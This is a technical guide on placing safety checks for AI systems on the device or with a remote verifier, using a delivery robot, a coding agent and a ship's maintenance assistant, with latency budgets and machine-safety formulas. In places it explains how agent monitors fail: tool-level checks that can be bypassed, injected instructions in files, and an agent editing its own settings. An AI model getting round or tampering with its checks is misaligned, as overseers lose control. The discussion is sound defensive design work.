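# Placing safety checks between a local AI system and a remote verifier

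## What a safety check consists of, and what it means to run it locally or remotely

A safety check on an AI system is a step in which a program or a person decides whether an action the system proposes may take effect. If the system runs on a robot, a laptop or a ship's computer, the check can run locally on the same machine, remotely on another machine on a network, or partly in each place. A local check works without a connection, but it can use only the computing power and data available there. A remote check can use larger models, fresher data and human reviewers, but it depends on a connection that adds delay and can fail.

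*Advies praktijkproef Starship bezorgrobot* (van Petegem, van Nes and colleagues, 2018), written for the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, reviews a plan by the delivery-robot maker Starship Technologies for a trial bringing pizzas to customers in a district of Rotterdam. Under the plan, the robot's own software and two people could each stop it from crossing a road. The software would slow or halt the robot when its sensors picked up an obstacle. An operator in Tallinn or Washington, D.C., would permit or refuse each crossing, and the robot would stand still until the operator answered. A handler would also walk within a metre of the robot, ready to take over the controls. The reviewers found no clear protocol for which of the two people should step in when the robot got stuck.

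Practice has changed since then, though remote people are still involved. Serve Robotics has over 2,000 pavement robots, and its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) describes remote supervisors who watch the fleet over mobile video and can help at intersections. Electro Optics, a trade magazine, reports that Starship's robots are more than 99% autonomous, with human assistants on standby, which suggests that people there no longer routinely make a decision before every crossing.

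### The parts of a check

Each of these interventions has the same five parts. *Evidence* is the information about the proposed action and its surroundings, such as camera images or the text of a command. *Reference data* is what the check compares the evidence against, such as a map of forbidden zones, a blocklist, a threshold, an approved manual, or the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a known-good program. The *verification logic* turns the evidence and reference data into a *verdict*, usually yes or no. This logic may be a set of rules, a program, a trained model or a person's judgement. The *enforcement point* is where the action goes through or stops.

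In the Rotterdam plan, these parts were far apart. Radar and nine cameras on the robot collected the evidence, and the video went to the operator. Some of the reference data was a map on the robot, which a handler would make in the first phase by steering the robot round the district and recording where it could drive and cross. Some was the operator's own knowledge, and the SWOV experts worried that a person in Tallinn or Washington might not know Dutch traffic rules well enough. The operator made the judgement in the control room, and the verdict went back over the network to Rotterdam, where the robot's motors and brakes carried it out.

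*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a checking cycle for an agent that works through software tools. The agent proposes a tool call *t* while its environment is in state *s*. A monitor suspends the call, computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ is a model of what each call does, and applies a policy Π to *s′*. If Π returns a block, the monitor discards *s′*, leaves the state at *s* and sends the agent feedback so that it can try something else. Otherwise the call runs and *s′* becomes the current state. Π doesn't have to run on the same machine as the agent, but a call that acts on the laptop has to be suspended and released on the laptop.

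Distinguishing the parts of a safety check is useful because each can fail while the others work. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents, gives the example of a compromised directory that returns a wrong address. The monitor applies its rule correctly, but the message still goes to the wrong place because the reference data is wrong.

*Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (GRASP Lab, 2026) includes the companies' accounts of two crashes in Chicago in March 2026, both of delivery robots into bus shelters. In the first, three internal sensors on a Serve robot failed at once, so the onboard check had bad evidence. Two days later, a remote operator for Coco Robotics chose to steer around a post and sent the robot through a pane of glass that dull light had made hard to see. The evidence was poor in both cases, but in the second a human decided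 to send the robot forward. Accordingly, Serve changed its software to slow the robots near bus shelters, and Coco gave its operators more training and clearer guidance.

A check is local if its verification logic runs on the device, and remote if the logic or the person doing the checking is across the network. Where the AI model runs doesn't determine which it is. *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an opinion article from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), argues that industry has moved models onto equipment while leaving policy enforcement and logging in the cloud. When the connection drops, the model keeps running without the check. The article doesn't count such systems, but for any one of them, a reviewer can ask which of the five parts of the check still work without a network connection.

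### Three running examples

The *local system* is the AI system whose actions are being checked, and it runs on a device near the user or the equipment. The *remote verifier* is a program or person, reached over a network, that approves, blocks or reviews the local system's actions.

On the delivery robot, the local system is the driving software and the remote verifier is the operator who approves crossings over a video link. The harm is a collision. Starship's 2018 robot weighed 25 kg, carried up to 10 kg more and kept to 6 km/h, while Serve Robotics gives a top speed of 18 km/h for its third generation. The SWOV experts rated the chance that an operator would let the robot cross at an unsafe moment as high and the consequences as moderate, though they did not intend their scale to measure absolute risk. Their reasons all concerned the operator's evidence: the cameras sit low, parked cars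 block the view, images get worse in darkness or fog, and the operator may miss a siren. A local check can make up for some of this after the operator has approved the crossing. Starship Technologies tells road users that a robot may start to cross and then reverse if it detects a car.

The coding agent is a program on a developer's laptop in which a language model reads and writes files, runs commands and installs software packages. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that whatever the model outputs runs, by default, with the user's full authority. The remote verifier in this example is a policy server that the developer's employer operates, with a security engineer to handle hard cases. The possible harms include deleted work, a leaked password and a malicious package in the company's product.

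The maintenance assistant runs on a computer in a ship's engine control room. It answers the crew's questions from manuals stored on board and proposes settings for pumps and engines. The remote verifier is an engineering office ashore. Because the ship has no routine connection, the office can approve documents and settings before departure and review the logs afterwards, but it cannot check answers to questions that come up at sea. Bad advice can wreck an engine or injure the person who follows it. The enforcement point is sometimes a control system that accepts or rejects a setting, and sometimes an engineer who does the work by hand.

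*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents in predictive maintenance, tests whether a value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. This kind of check would fit on board. Other monitors check where a value came from and which tool may receive it. The two kinds catch different errors, so a designer can run them together.

### Why a remote verifier still needs something on the device

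Computer security researchers worked out what makes a check trustworthy long before AI agents existed. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though any of them might write a program to seize control of it. The study's central idea is the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

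Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that carry out the check. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can remove the protection. The system must always invoke it, and any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

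A Honeywell computer of the period, the HIS 635, failed all three requirements when it ran its usual operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, often while doing work for a user. If the operating system was counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. A number of penetration exercises against the operating system had also succeeded, which Anderson considered enough evidence that it could not protect itself from tampering.

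Li and colleagues found the same pattern in coding agents. In thirteen experiments on three widely used agents, they found access checks inside individual tools, so a file write that one tool refuses can still go through another route. They also judge that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. The prompt, the user's request and the contents of any file the agent opens all reach the same model, which cannot reliably tell them apart, and nothing outside the model enforces the rules.

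*Kairos* (2026) puts the monitor lower down, where the host computer handles input and output, because a monitor at the tool level sees only the actions that an agent declares. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves more generally that a monitor keeps an agent within its contract, however the language model behaves, if the monitor intercepts every relevant effect and interprets each one correctly.

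For an action on the device, both of those assumptions are about the device. A program in a data centre can send a refusal, but it cannot directly stop a motor in Rotterdam. Something on the robot has to keep the wheels still while the request is under way, pass on the evidence unaltered, confirm that the reply is genuine and then act on it. If the driving software can reach the motors by a path that avoids this point, the remote verifier does not meet the second requirement, however accurate its decisions. Anderson left communications protection, user identification and physical security outside the reference monitor concept, but a designer who moves the verification logic across a network has to protect the communications as well.

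An advantage of this arrangement is that a gate that holds an action and tests the signature on a reply can be small enough to analyse, unlike a large model that interprets street video. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) proposes a similar layer of hard-coded logic on the device, with no AI in it, that validates every action before execution, whether a local model or a cloud model chose it. The proposal is conceptual and the paper reports no measurements, but factories have long used something similar. As NSPE describes it, a programmable logic controller (the small industrial computer that opens a valve or stops a pump) keeps its control rules and safety interlocks at the machine, and the network adds monitoring and coordination but no authority.

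Blocking an action depends on the device only when the action takes effect there. Only the laptop can stop the coding agent from deleting a file on it, but if the agent tries to add code to the company's shared repository, the repository's server can reject the code even when someone has tampered with the laptop.

### Terms for delay and disconnection

Checks differ in speed, and sometimes no verdict comes at all. The *deadline* is the latest moment a verdict can still prevent the harm. To *fail open* is to let the action proceed when no verdict arrives, and to *fail closed* is to stop it. A *safe state* is a condition that the system can reach and hold without outside help and with acceptably low risk. The delivery robot is in a safe state when it has halted on the pavement, but not when it has halted in the middle of the road. Under the Rotterdam plan, a robot that lost its link would park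 on the pavement or, if it was already crossing, finish crossing and then stop.

A *lease* is a permission, limited in time and scope, that the remote verifier grants in advance for the local system to use while disconnected. For example, the operator might clear the robot to cross two named side streets during the next ten minutes. *Staleness* is how far the reference data on the device lags behind the current version. For example, a ship that last loaded its manuals 60 days ago may hold a procedure that the manufacturer has since withdrawn. *Attestation* is signed evidence from a device about the software it is running, which another party can assess.

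### Five connectivity regimes

How far a design can rely on a remote verifier depends on how reliable its connection is. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) sort deployments into five regimes, which they present as their own proposal rather than an established standard.

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive | Main concerns |
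|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Persistent broadband to the cloud | In the cloud, or split | Continuously, under the provider's control | Privacy in transit; trust in the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours local computing | On the device, with the cloud as fallback | By frequent synchronisation | Trust split between two places; leaks through the fallback |
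| C2, offline-capable | Works offline, synchronises periodically | On the device | In scheduled windows | Integrity of updates; limits on staleness |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | On the device | As signed files over controlled channels | Supply chain; origin of the files |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | On the device, with everything loaded beforehand | By hand, with verification before use | Insiders; covert channels; ability to audit |

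C0 and C1 can have the same link and differ only in where the model runs, so the regimes are not a strict scale of connectivity. The coding agent is in C0 when it calls a model in a data centre, in C1 when the model runs on the laptop with the cloud as a fallback, and in C2 when the developer sets it up to work through a long flight and synchronise on landing.

The delivery robot fits C1 because its driving software is on board and the operator is normally within reach. The Rotterdam design does not belong in C2, even though its robot can move without a link, because the robot has to stop when the connection fails and so cannot do its job offline.

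The ship is in C3. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list maritime settings among those where a design that relies on the cloud fails. They also count permanently installed one-way links as C3, so the ship would still be in C3 if it had a satellite feed that delivered signed manuals but carried nothing back. It would move to C4 only if the owner cut the assistant's computer off from every outside network and had the crew carry each update aboard by hand.

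## Choosing a side for each check

Checks on the same machine can belong on different sides. The delivery robot has to react to a child stepping in front of it without asking anyone, but it cannot know that the police closed a street this morning unless someone tells it. A designer therefore places the checks one at a time, starting from a list of harmful actions. Each entry should be concrete enough that two reviewers would agree on whether it had happened. "The robot enters the road while a car is approaching" passes that test, and "the robot drives unsafely" doesn't. For each action, the designer writes one check that would stop it and notes the evidence and reference data that the check needs. Five questions then help to decide where its verification logic should run:

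1. What is the deadline?
2. Can someone undo the action afterwards?
3. Where is the information that the check needs?
4. Whom does the check guard against?
5. What private data would have to leave the device?

A check with a short deadline can't run on the remote side, and a check can't rely on the local side alone if an adversary controls the device. The other answers mostly affect the drawbacks of a placement.

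### Deadline and reversibility

Rüb and Gerhards estimate that a small controller reacts to its own sensors in under a millisecond, while a request to a model in the cloud takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds and varies unpredictably. A pavement robot travelling at 18 km/h covers five metres in a second, so its obstacle check has to be on board. A check with a tight deadline also has to be simple, because by the same estimates a small language model on the device needs between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to reason its way to an answer, which can be longer than a request to a server takes.

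If someone can undo the action, the verdict may arrive after it. When the coding agent rewrites a file under version control (software that keeps every earlier version), a reviewer can restore the old text an hour later. But nobody can restore a deleted folder that has no backup, or take back a password the agent has sent to a stranger.

Designers can sometimes change which side a check needs to be on. If "delete" on the laptop moves files into a holding folder for a day, a slow remote check becomes acceptable for an action that would otherwise need a fast local one.

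### Where the information is

Network engineers faced a similar placement problem in the 1980s. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered which functions a network should perform and which it should leave to the programs at its ends. Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's. The copy can fail if the disk returns bad data, the software copies the data incorrectly, the processor or memory has a temporary fault, the network loses or alters a packet, or either computer crashes halfway.

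Checking every packet in the network catches only the packet errors. Instead, A can store a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, with the file. After the transfer, the program on B reads the file back from disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A, which compares the two values and starts again if they differ. This catches damage from any of the causes, however good or bad the network is. The general argument is that a function belongs where there is enough knowledge to perform it completely, which in a network is usually at the ends.

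Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT where programmers relied on a check in the wrong place. The network verified each packet on every hop between gateways (the computers that joined the local networks), but nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Parts of an operating system's source code passed through it repeatedly, and the owners ended up comparing their files by hand with old printouts.

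A check placed where information is incomplete can still save work. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of *n* messages arrives whole with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 messages and under 1% for 500. Resending individual messages inside the network therefore takes much less time than resending the whole file, although only the final checksum establishes that the copy is right. Similarly, a rough filter on the laptop can keep many requests from reaching the policy server, which still makes the final decision.

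By this reasoning, a safety check belongs on whichever side has the relevant facts. The robot's sensors are the best source on whether its path is clear, while the employer's server is the better source on whether someone reported a software package as malicious an hour ago.

A mining accident that NSPE describes shows how quickly local conditions can change. In 2023, autonomous haul trucks at an Australian coal mine lost contact with their central systems, and an excavator operator left his cab during the outage. As he was returning, the connection came back, and a truck resumed work, reversed and hit the excavator. Nobody was hurt. A central system could give the truck permission to resume, but whether the space behind it was clear depended on conditions in the pit at that moment.

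A connection also doesn't supply facts that the sensors missed. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and dragged her more than 20 feet while pulling over. NSPE notes that it was online at the time.

The end-to-end argument applies only in part, because the file transfer can discover damage afterwards and try again, while a collision allows no second attempt. Saltzer and colleagues show how timing changes the answer. In a live phone call, holding back speech until the network has repaired every packet disrupts the conversation, and a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. In a recorded message, a short delay does no harm, and accuracy matters more because the listener can't ask. They therefore call the argument a guideline, not an absolute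 rule.

The knowledge a check needs may also be split between the two sides. Approving a crossing requires a view of the street, which the robot has, and news of road closures, which reaches the control room first. It usually makes sense to send across whichever information is smaller and changes more slowly. Sending a list of closed streets to the robot is easier than sending live video from all its cameras to the control room.

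A more serious limit is that the 1984 example assumes both computers are honest and want the transfer to succeed. In *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design*, Clark and Blumenthal (2011) examine trust as a factor in where to place functions. They point out that a checksum cannot expose a computer that deliberately corrupts the file and then returns the checksum of the correct version.

People often can't trust those who send them email, so many rely on a mail server to filter out spam and viruses before delivery. The server can compare messages to many recipients, and it protects computers with flaws that would let a virus in before the local virus checker detected it. Online games also keep much of their logic on servers, partly to prevent cheating. Clark and Blumenthal propose replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", meaning that a function belongs where the people who depend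 on it can trust it to work properly.

Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, likewise argues that where a function belongs depends on who is responsible for it and whom they can trust. Computers on the internet slow their own transmissions when the network is crowded. Moors objects that preventing congestion is the network's responsibility, yet this arrangement relies on the goodwill of the computers' owners, which cannot be assumed. An employer responsible for a product's security has a similar problem if it relies on a check that any developer can switch off.

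### Whom the check guards against

MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that rely on a client (the program on the user's machine) to protect them. In its example, a server accepts one command to log in and another to change a user's address. The client sends the address change only after a successful login, so the server doesn't check that the user has logged in. An attacker can delete the login step from the client and change the address without logging in.

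Leaving security checks to the client is still a common mistake. In mid-2026, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing of reported vulnerabilities, had 285 under CWE-602, the category for this mistake. The listing also includes a prize-draw plugin whose server accepted whatever prize number the visitor's machine sent, so an attacker could always claim the most valuable prize. MITRE cites a 2022 study that found 56 vulnerabilities in industrial equipment from ten vendors, and several of those vendors had left authentication to the client.

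MITRE advises designers to repeat on the server every security check that the client performs. The client's check is still useful because it lets honest users see immediately what is wrong with a request. It also helps detect attacks, since a request that the genuine client would have refused suggests that someone has altered the client.

The coding agent has the same problem whenever a check guards against the developer. If the company forbids unreviewed code in its shared repository, a program on the laptop can warn the developer. But a developer with administrator rights can remove that program, so the repository's server has to enforce the rule.

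A check against malfunction doesn't face deliberate tampering, because faults such as a worn sensor or a bug in the driving software are unintentional, and the people who run the robot want the check to work. The main requirement is that a fault in the driving software should not also disable the check.

This also explains an apparent conflict between MITRE's advice and NSPE's article, which says that "authority must reside where consequences occur" and calls for enforcement on the equipment. In MITRE's cases, the consequences occur on the server, so both rules put the decisive check there. Neither rule helps when the user is the adversary and the harm occurs on the user's own device.

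For that case, a company can use the operating system to take some control away from the user. *Managed settings*, in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a sample policy file that blocks two file reads and makes the agent ignore permission rules from the user's files. A company can deliver such settings from Anthropic's servers or install them on the laptop through the operating system. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the installed version gives stronger guarantees on company-managed devices, because the operating system can stop the user from editing the file. The strength of a rule therefore depends less on where it comes from than on who can change the rule, or the program that applies it, on the laptop.

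The same test applies when the check guards against the AI system itself. A coding agent normally has the developer's permissions, so it can edit any settings file that the developer can. A local check on the agent therefore has to run where the agent can't tamper with it, for instance under a separate account.

Saltzer and colleagues made a related exception to their own argument. They accepted that a network might encrypt all traffic, whatever the programs at the ends do, to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out readable information. Moors gives a military example, in which an organisation buys commercial computers that nobody has proved trustworthy and encrypts their traffic on the link outside them. A check can therefore sit right beside the machine it guards against, provided the machine can't alter the check.

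Injected instructions are commands that an attacker hides in a web page or file for the model to read. At first, the attacker controls only text, so a fixed local rule, such as a ban on writing outside the project folder, works the same regardless of what the text contains. Sending the decision to a remote language model may add little protection if that model reads the same page and can be misled by the same instructions. However, once the injected instructions get the agent to edit its own settings, the designer again faces the problem of an untrustworthy AI system.

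An outside attacker who breaks into the laptop can defeat the checks that run on it, but the shared repository's check still works. An outside attacker who attacks the network can delay or block remote verdicts. Remote checking also concentrates risk, since an attacker who takes over the policy server can approve actions on every laptop that relies on it.

### Private data and the case of age verification

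A remote check needs evidence, and the evidence may be more sensitive than the action it concerns. Rüb and Gerhards give the example of a home voice assistant, where remote processing would send household audio to the cloud. They recommend keeping the speech recognition and the language model in the house. For factory machines, they suggest having a cheap controller analyse vibration continuously and send a snapshot only when it finds an anomaly. The coding agent can likewise send the policy server a package's name and hash without sending the company's source code.

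The fullest comparison of the two sides comes from online age checks, which 25 US states legally required of pornography websites in January 2026. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) compares ways of doing these checks by several properties, two of which directly concern placement. *Assurance* is the probability that the check correctly identifies its target, here a minor trying to get in. *Data protection* is how well the check preserves privacy and data security. Liu and Scheffler base their comparison on how the systems work and don't measure error rates for either placement.

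With on-device checking, a phone stores the credential, verifies it and tells the website only that the visitor is over 18. This protects personal data better because no identity document or selfie has to leave the phone. But the result may be less reliable. The phone may be unable to reach the issuer's status service, so it could accept a licence that the state has since revoked. It may also examine documents less thoroughly than a specialised server, and someone may have tampered with the phone.

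With remote checking, a server receives the document or selfie and returns the statement about age. The server can run stronger document checks, look for fraud across many visitors and apply one policy to everyone. But sensitive material crosses the network, and the server's operator may leak it or keep it illegally.

Some of the losses on the device come from missing revocation data, and regular downloads of a revocation list would reduce them. Others come from tampering, which downloads don't prevent. The teenager holding the phone is the person the check is meant to stop, so a website that accepts the phone's result without verifying it has the weakness described in CWE-602. The delivery robot's obstacle check also runs on the device, but it avoids both problems because it guards against malfunction and needs no revocation list.

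Cryptography can ease the trade-off for age checks. With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone proves that a state-issued credential shows the holder is over 18, without revealing anything else. The website verifies the proof with the state's public key, so it doesn't have to trust the phone's software. The credential must carry the issuer's digital signature, but Liu and Scheffler note that many states leave it out of the barcodes on their physical licences.

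If a phone or browser stores a result such as "verified for 30 days", the result applies to whoever is using the device, so a child can borrow a parent's device and get in. Tennessee's law requires websites to match the visitor's face to an identity document and to repeat the check after at most 60 minutes. Liu and Scheffler judge that this raises assurance but considerably reduces data protection and convenience.

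The ship's assistant has a similar problem when several engineers share one terminal. An open login proves only that an authorized person logged in earlier in the watch, so the assistant should ask for a personal code each time an engineer approves a setting. It can verify the code on board.

### Ten checks placed

The table applies the five questions to the three examples. Each row gives the check's main side and the answer that decided it.

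| System | Check | Side | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Stop for an obstacle in the path | Local | Deadline: the robot can cover five metres in a second |
| Delivery robot | Approve the start of a crossing at a difficult junction | Remote | Information: it takes a person's judgement, and the robot can wait on the pavement |
| Delivery robot | Avoid a street that the police closed this morning | Remote | Information: the news reaches the control room first |
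| Coding agent | Refuse to delete files outside the project folder | Local | Reversibility: there may be no backup, and a fixed rule is enough |
| Coding agent | Keep passwords out of text for outside services | Local | Private data: a remote check would itself receive the passwords |
| Coding agent | Refuse a package that someone has reported as malicious | Remote | Information: new reports keep arriving, and the installation can wait |
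| Coding agent | Keep unreviewed code out of the shared repository | Remote | Adversary: the developer controls the laptop |
| Maintenance assistant | Keep a pump setting within the machine's limits | Local | Deadline: no verdict from shore can arrive in time |
| Maintenance assistant | Approve a manual before it goes on board | Remote | Information: the office knows which revision is valid |
| Maintenance assistant | Confirm that the engineer on watch approved a setting | Local | Information: the engineer is in the engine room |

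Some of these placements depend on the circumstances. For example, if the laptop's operating system kept deleted files for a day, the deletion check could move to the server.

The password check becomes harder to place if the employer also worries about a developer who deliberately uses the coding agent to send customer records out of the company. The adversary question then favors a remote check, because the developer can remove a scanner from the laptop. The private-data question still favors a local check, because a company server that scanned every outgoing message would see the developer's personal text and accumulate copies of the records it was protecting. Reversibility gives no reason to relax either concern, since nobody can recall the records once they are out.

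A reasonable solution is to use two checks that need different evidence. A scanner on the laptop reads the content and catches accidents and most injected instructions. A gateway on the company's network reads only the destination and blocks services that the company hasn't approved. These checks can still miss a developer who sends the records to an approved service, or who takes the laptop home and connects from there. If the company considers that risk serious, it has to accept less privacy and inspect content remotely, perhaps only for the few projects that handle customer records.

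Suppose that a week after the ship departs, the manufacturer of a pump on board lowers its maximum pressure from 8 bar to 7. The assistant proposes 7.5 bar, and the local check approves it because the stored manual still gives 8. By the information question, the check belongs at the office ashore, which has the new limit, but the deadline rules that out because the crew needs the pump tonight and has no connection. The phone that cannot learn of a revoked licence has the same gap, but on the ship a mistake may burst a seal.

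Moving the check would not help, so the designer has to change what the assistant may do. The assistant could propose only settings at least 20% below the stored limit, here 6.4 bar or less, and have an engineer raise the pressure in small steps while watching the gauge. This margin covers only changes to the limit of less than 20%, and it does not help if the manufacturer has withdrawn a repair procedure entirely. For dangerous repairs, the assistant should show when the manual was last confirmed and leave the decision to the chief engineer.

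## Working out how long a check may take

A rough deadline is enough to decide which side a check belongs on, but building the check takes figures in milliseconds. A *latency budget* lists every step that uses up time before the deadline, with an allowance for each. (Latency is the engineer's word for delay.) A remote check has six steps:

1. Sensing: the camera or other sensor captures the event.
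2. Local processing: the device prepares the evidence and the request.
3. Network round trip: the request travels out and the reply travels back.
4. Queueing: the request waits while the verifier deals with earlier ones.
5. Verdict: the verification logic runs.
6. Actuation: the enforcement point acts on the reply, for example by applying the brakes.

The six steps together must take less time than the deadline, which the designer finds by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 2 m/s when it recognises a kerb 1.5 metres ahead, and it asks a remote verifier whether it may cross without slowing down first. Braking at 2 m/s² takes one metre. The robot covers the remaining half metre in 250 milliseconds, so all six steps must finish within that time.

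The network figures in the table were measured in *ReDrone5G*, in which Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew a drone connected to a commercial 5G network in Sivas, Türkiye, and timed how long the ground station waited for each command to be acknowledged. The other figures are illustrative. The right-hand column gives the 99th percentile, the time that a step exceeds in only one of every hundred runs.

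| Step | Average (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 40 | 50 |
| Local processing | 20 | 30 |
| Network round trip | 98 | 175 |
| Queueing | 5 | 40 |
| Verdict | 40 | 70 |
| Actuation, until the brakes grip | 20 | 25 |
| Sum | 223 | 390 |

On average the robot has 27 milliseconds to spare, so a test with a few crossings would probably show no problem. But when every step is slow, the reply arrives 140 milliseconds too late, after the robot has entered the road.

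The average time for the whole check is the sum of the steps' averages, but percentiles don't add up this way. All six steps are rarely slow at once, unless something such as a congested network delays several of them together. In every case, if each step exceeds its allowance at most 1% of the time, the total exceeds 390 milliseconds at most 6% of the time. To keep overruns to 1% or less by this crude rule, the designer has to choose allowances that each step exceeds at most once in 600 times. The designer can instead measure the whole chain at once.

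When a check takes too long, the easiest fix is often to send the request earlier. If the robot sends its request ten metres before the kerb, the time available for the check grows from 250 milliseconds to 4.5 seconds. This works well for checking whether the police have closed the street, but badly for checking whether a car is coming, because a car at 15 m/s covers 67 metres in 4.5 seconds.

### Distance and the machine-safety formula

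A machine waiting for a verdict travels a distance equal to its speed times the delay. The table gives illustrative figures for a pavement robot at 2 m/s and a road vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

| Speed | 20 ms delay | 150 ms delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 4 cm | 30 cm | 2 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.3 m | 2.25 m | 15 m |

People move during the delay too, and factory engineers have a standard way to allow for this. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855, defines the *separation distance* as the minimum distance between the place where a protective device triggers and the hazard, such that nobody can reach the hazard before it stops. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the current edition:

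S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. T is the overall response time, from when the sensor triggers until the machine is safe. D_DS is how far a part of the body can get past the protective device before it triggers, and Z allows for things like measurement error and weakening brakes.

A slower check increases only the first term, K × T. If a machine stops 300 milliseconds after its sensor triggers, that term is 48 cm for a walking person. A remote verifier that adds 175 milliseconds raises it to 76 cm, and one that adds one second raises it to just over two metres.

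For a hazard that itself moves, the 2024 edition adds a further term, which Pilz gives as

S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t_SRP/CS²

Here v₀ is the machine's starting speed, d its deceleration, t_m the time it spends braking, a the acceleration it might still be under, and t_SRP/CS the response time of the safety control system. A robot moving at a steady 2 m/s and a pedestrian walking towards it close the gap at 3.6 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 54 cm during a 150-millisecond delay, rather than the 30 cm in the table. The last term grows with the square of the delay, which is a good reason to forbid the robot from speeding up while a request is pending.

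A designer of a pavement robot can borrow the method but should be careful with the numbers. ISO's standard protects people aged 14 and over and leaves out running, jumping and falling, but pavements have running children. The measurement rule is also unsuited to networks. According to Pilz, engineers measure T by taking the highest of ten readings. That is reasonable for a brake that behaves much the same every time, but ten readings have a 90% chance of missing a network delay that occurs once in a hundred requests.

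### What mobile networks deliver

The drone trial shows how much two networks can differ in their slowest replies. On a private 5G network in Trondheim, Mehmood and colleagues recorded an average round trip of 67.5 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 76, a gap of 8.5 milliseconds. On the public network in Sivas, the gap was 77 milliseconds. The two trials differed in location, load and routing, and the public one also ran through a virtual private network, so the comparison doesn't prove that private networks are better. The published distributions also summarise the data in one-second windows, which can hide shorter stalls.

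Most published latency figures leave out the slowest responses. ISPreview's *Opensignal Q1 2026 study ranks UK bottom for 5G mobile performance* (2026), for example, reports an average latency of 39.5 milliseconds across Europe on the common kind of 5G, which relies on a 4G core network. Standalone 5G was 17% faster, but users spent only 1.8% of their connection time on it.

An average over millions of users is also a poor guide to the delay for one robot. In *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era*, Rizvi, Heidemann and Plonka (2025) analysed the logs of a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of websites on servers close to users. The median delay was around 50 milliseconds in all four countries they studied. Yet for about 15% of the American and Indian devices, even the fastest recorded reply took more than 100 milliseconds, compared with under 5% in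 Germany and Spain. An employer with a single policy server should expect longer delays, since most of its users will be further from the server.

Latency averages leave out requests that never get through. Ofcom's *Mobile Matters* (2025) uses data that British phones collected between October 2024 and March 2025. TelecomLead's *UK mobile networks see Surge in 5G use but performance gaps persist* reports that, in Ofcom's study, latency stayed under 25 milliseconds on all networks, but 2.4% of 5G connection attempts and 4.3% of 4G attempts failed. A service contract that promises 99.9% uptime still permits about 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime a year, by NSPE's calculation, and many such contracts don't count outages shorter than 60 seconds, the time a robot moving at 2 m/s takes to cover 120 metres.

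For commands to a remotely driven car, *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (2026) attributes only 1.5 to 2 milliseconds of delay to the radio link. The internet connection between the mobile operator and the control centre adds over 50 milliseconds if the design must cover 99.999% of messages. Covering only 99% reduces the total to roughly 20 milliseconds. Placing the verifier in the same city can therefore save more time than installing a better antenna, and the choice of percentile matters as much as either.

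Even with a nearby server, some messages still take much longer than usual. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) drove around Minneapolis while exchanging data with a server in the same area. Commands to the car took a median of 17 milliseconds, but only 64% arrived within the 20 milliseconds that an industry body recommends. The camera images sent from the car are much larger, and 29% of the uncompressed frames took longer than 100 milliseconds. Compressing the video with H.265, a modern standard, reduced that to about 0.5%. For a remote check, sending less evidence may save more time than buying a faster connection.

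The late frames also came in clusters. Delays rose when the phone switched base stations, and in one drive with three cameras they climbed from 0.1 to 4 seconds during a bad spell of about half a minute. Frames that could not leave the car queued up, so later ones were more likely to be late.

Much of the delay would remain even with a perfect network, because cameras, video software, screens and motors all add to it. A designer who counts only network delay can therefore underestimate the total several times over. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed the whole remote-driving loop for a parked car in Luxembourg on commercial 4G and 5G. The loop took about 500 milliseconds on average, not counting the operator's reaction time, and up to 60% of that passed between the operator turning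 the wheel and the car's own wheel moving. One study they cite recommends a maximum of 170 milliseconds for remote driving.

### The black channel and the watchdog

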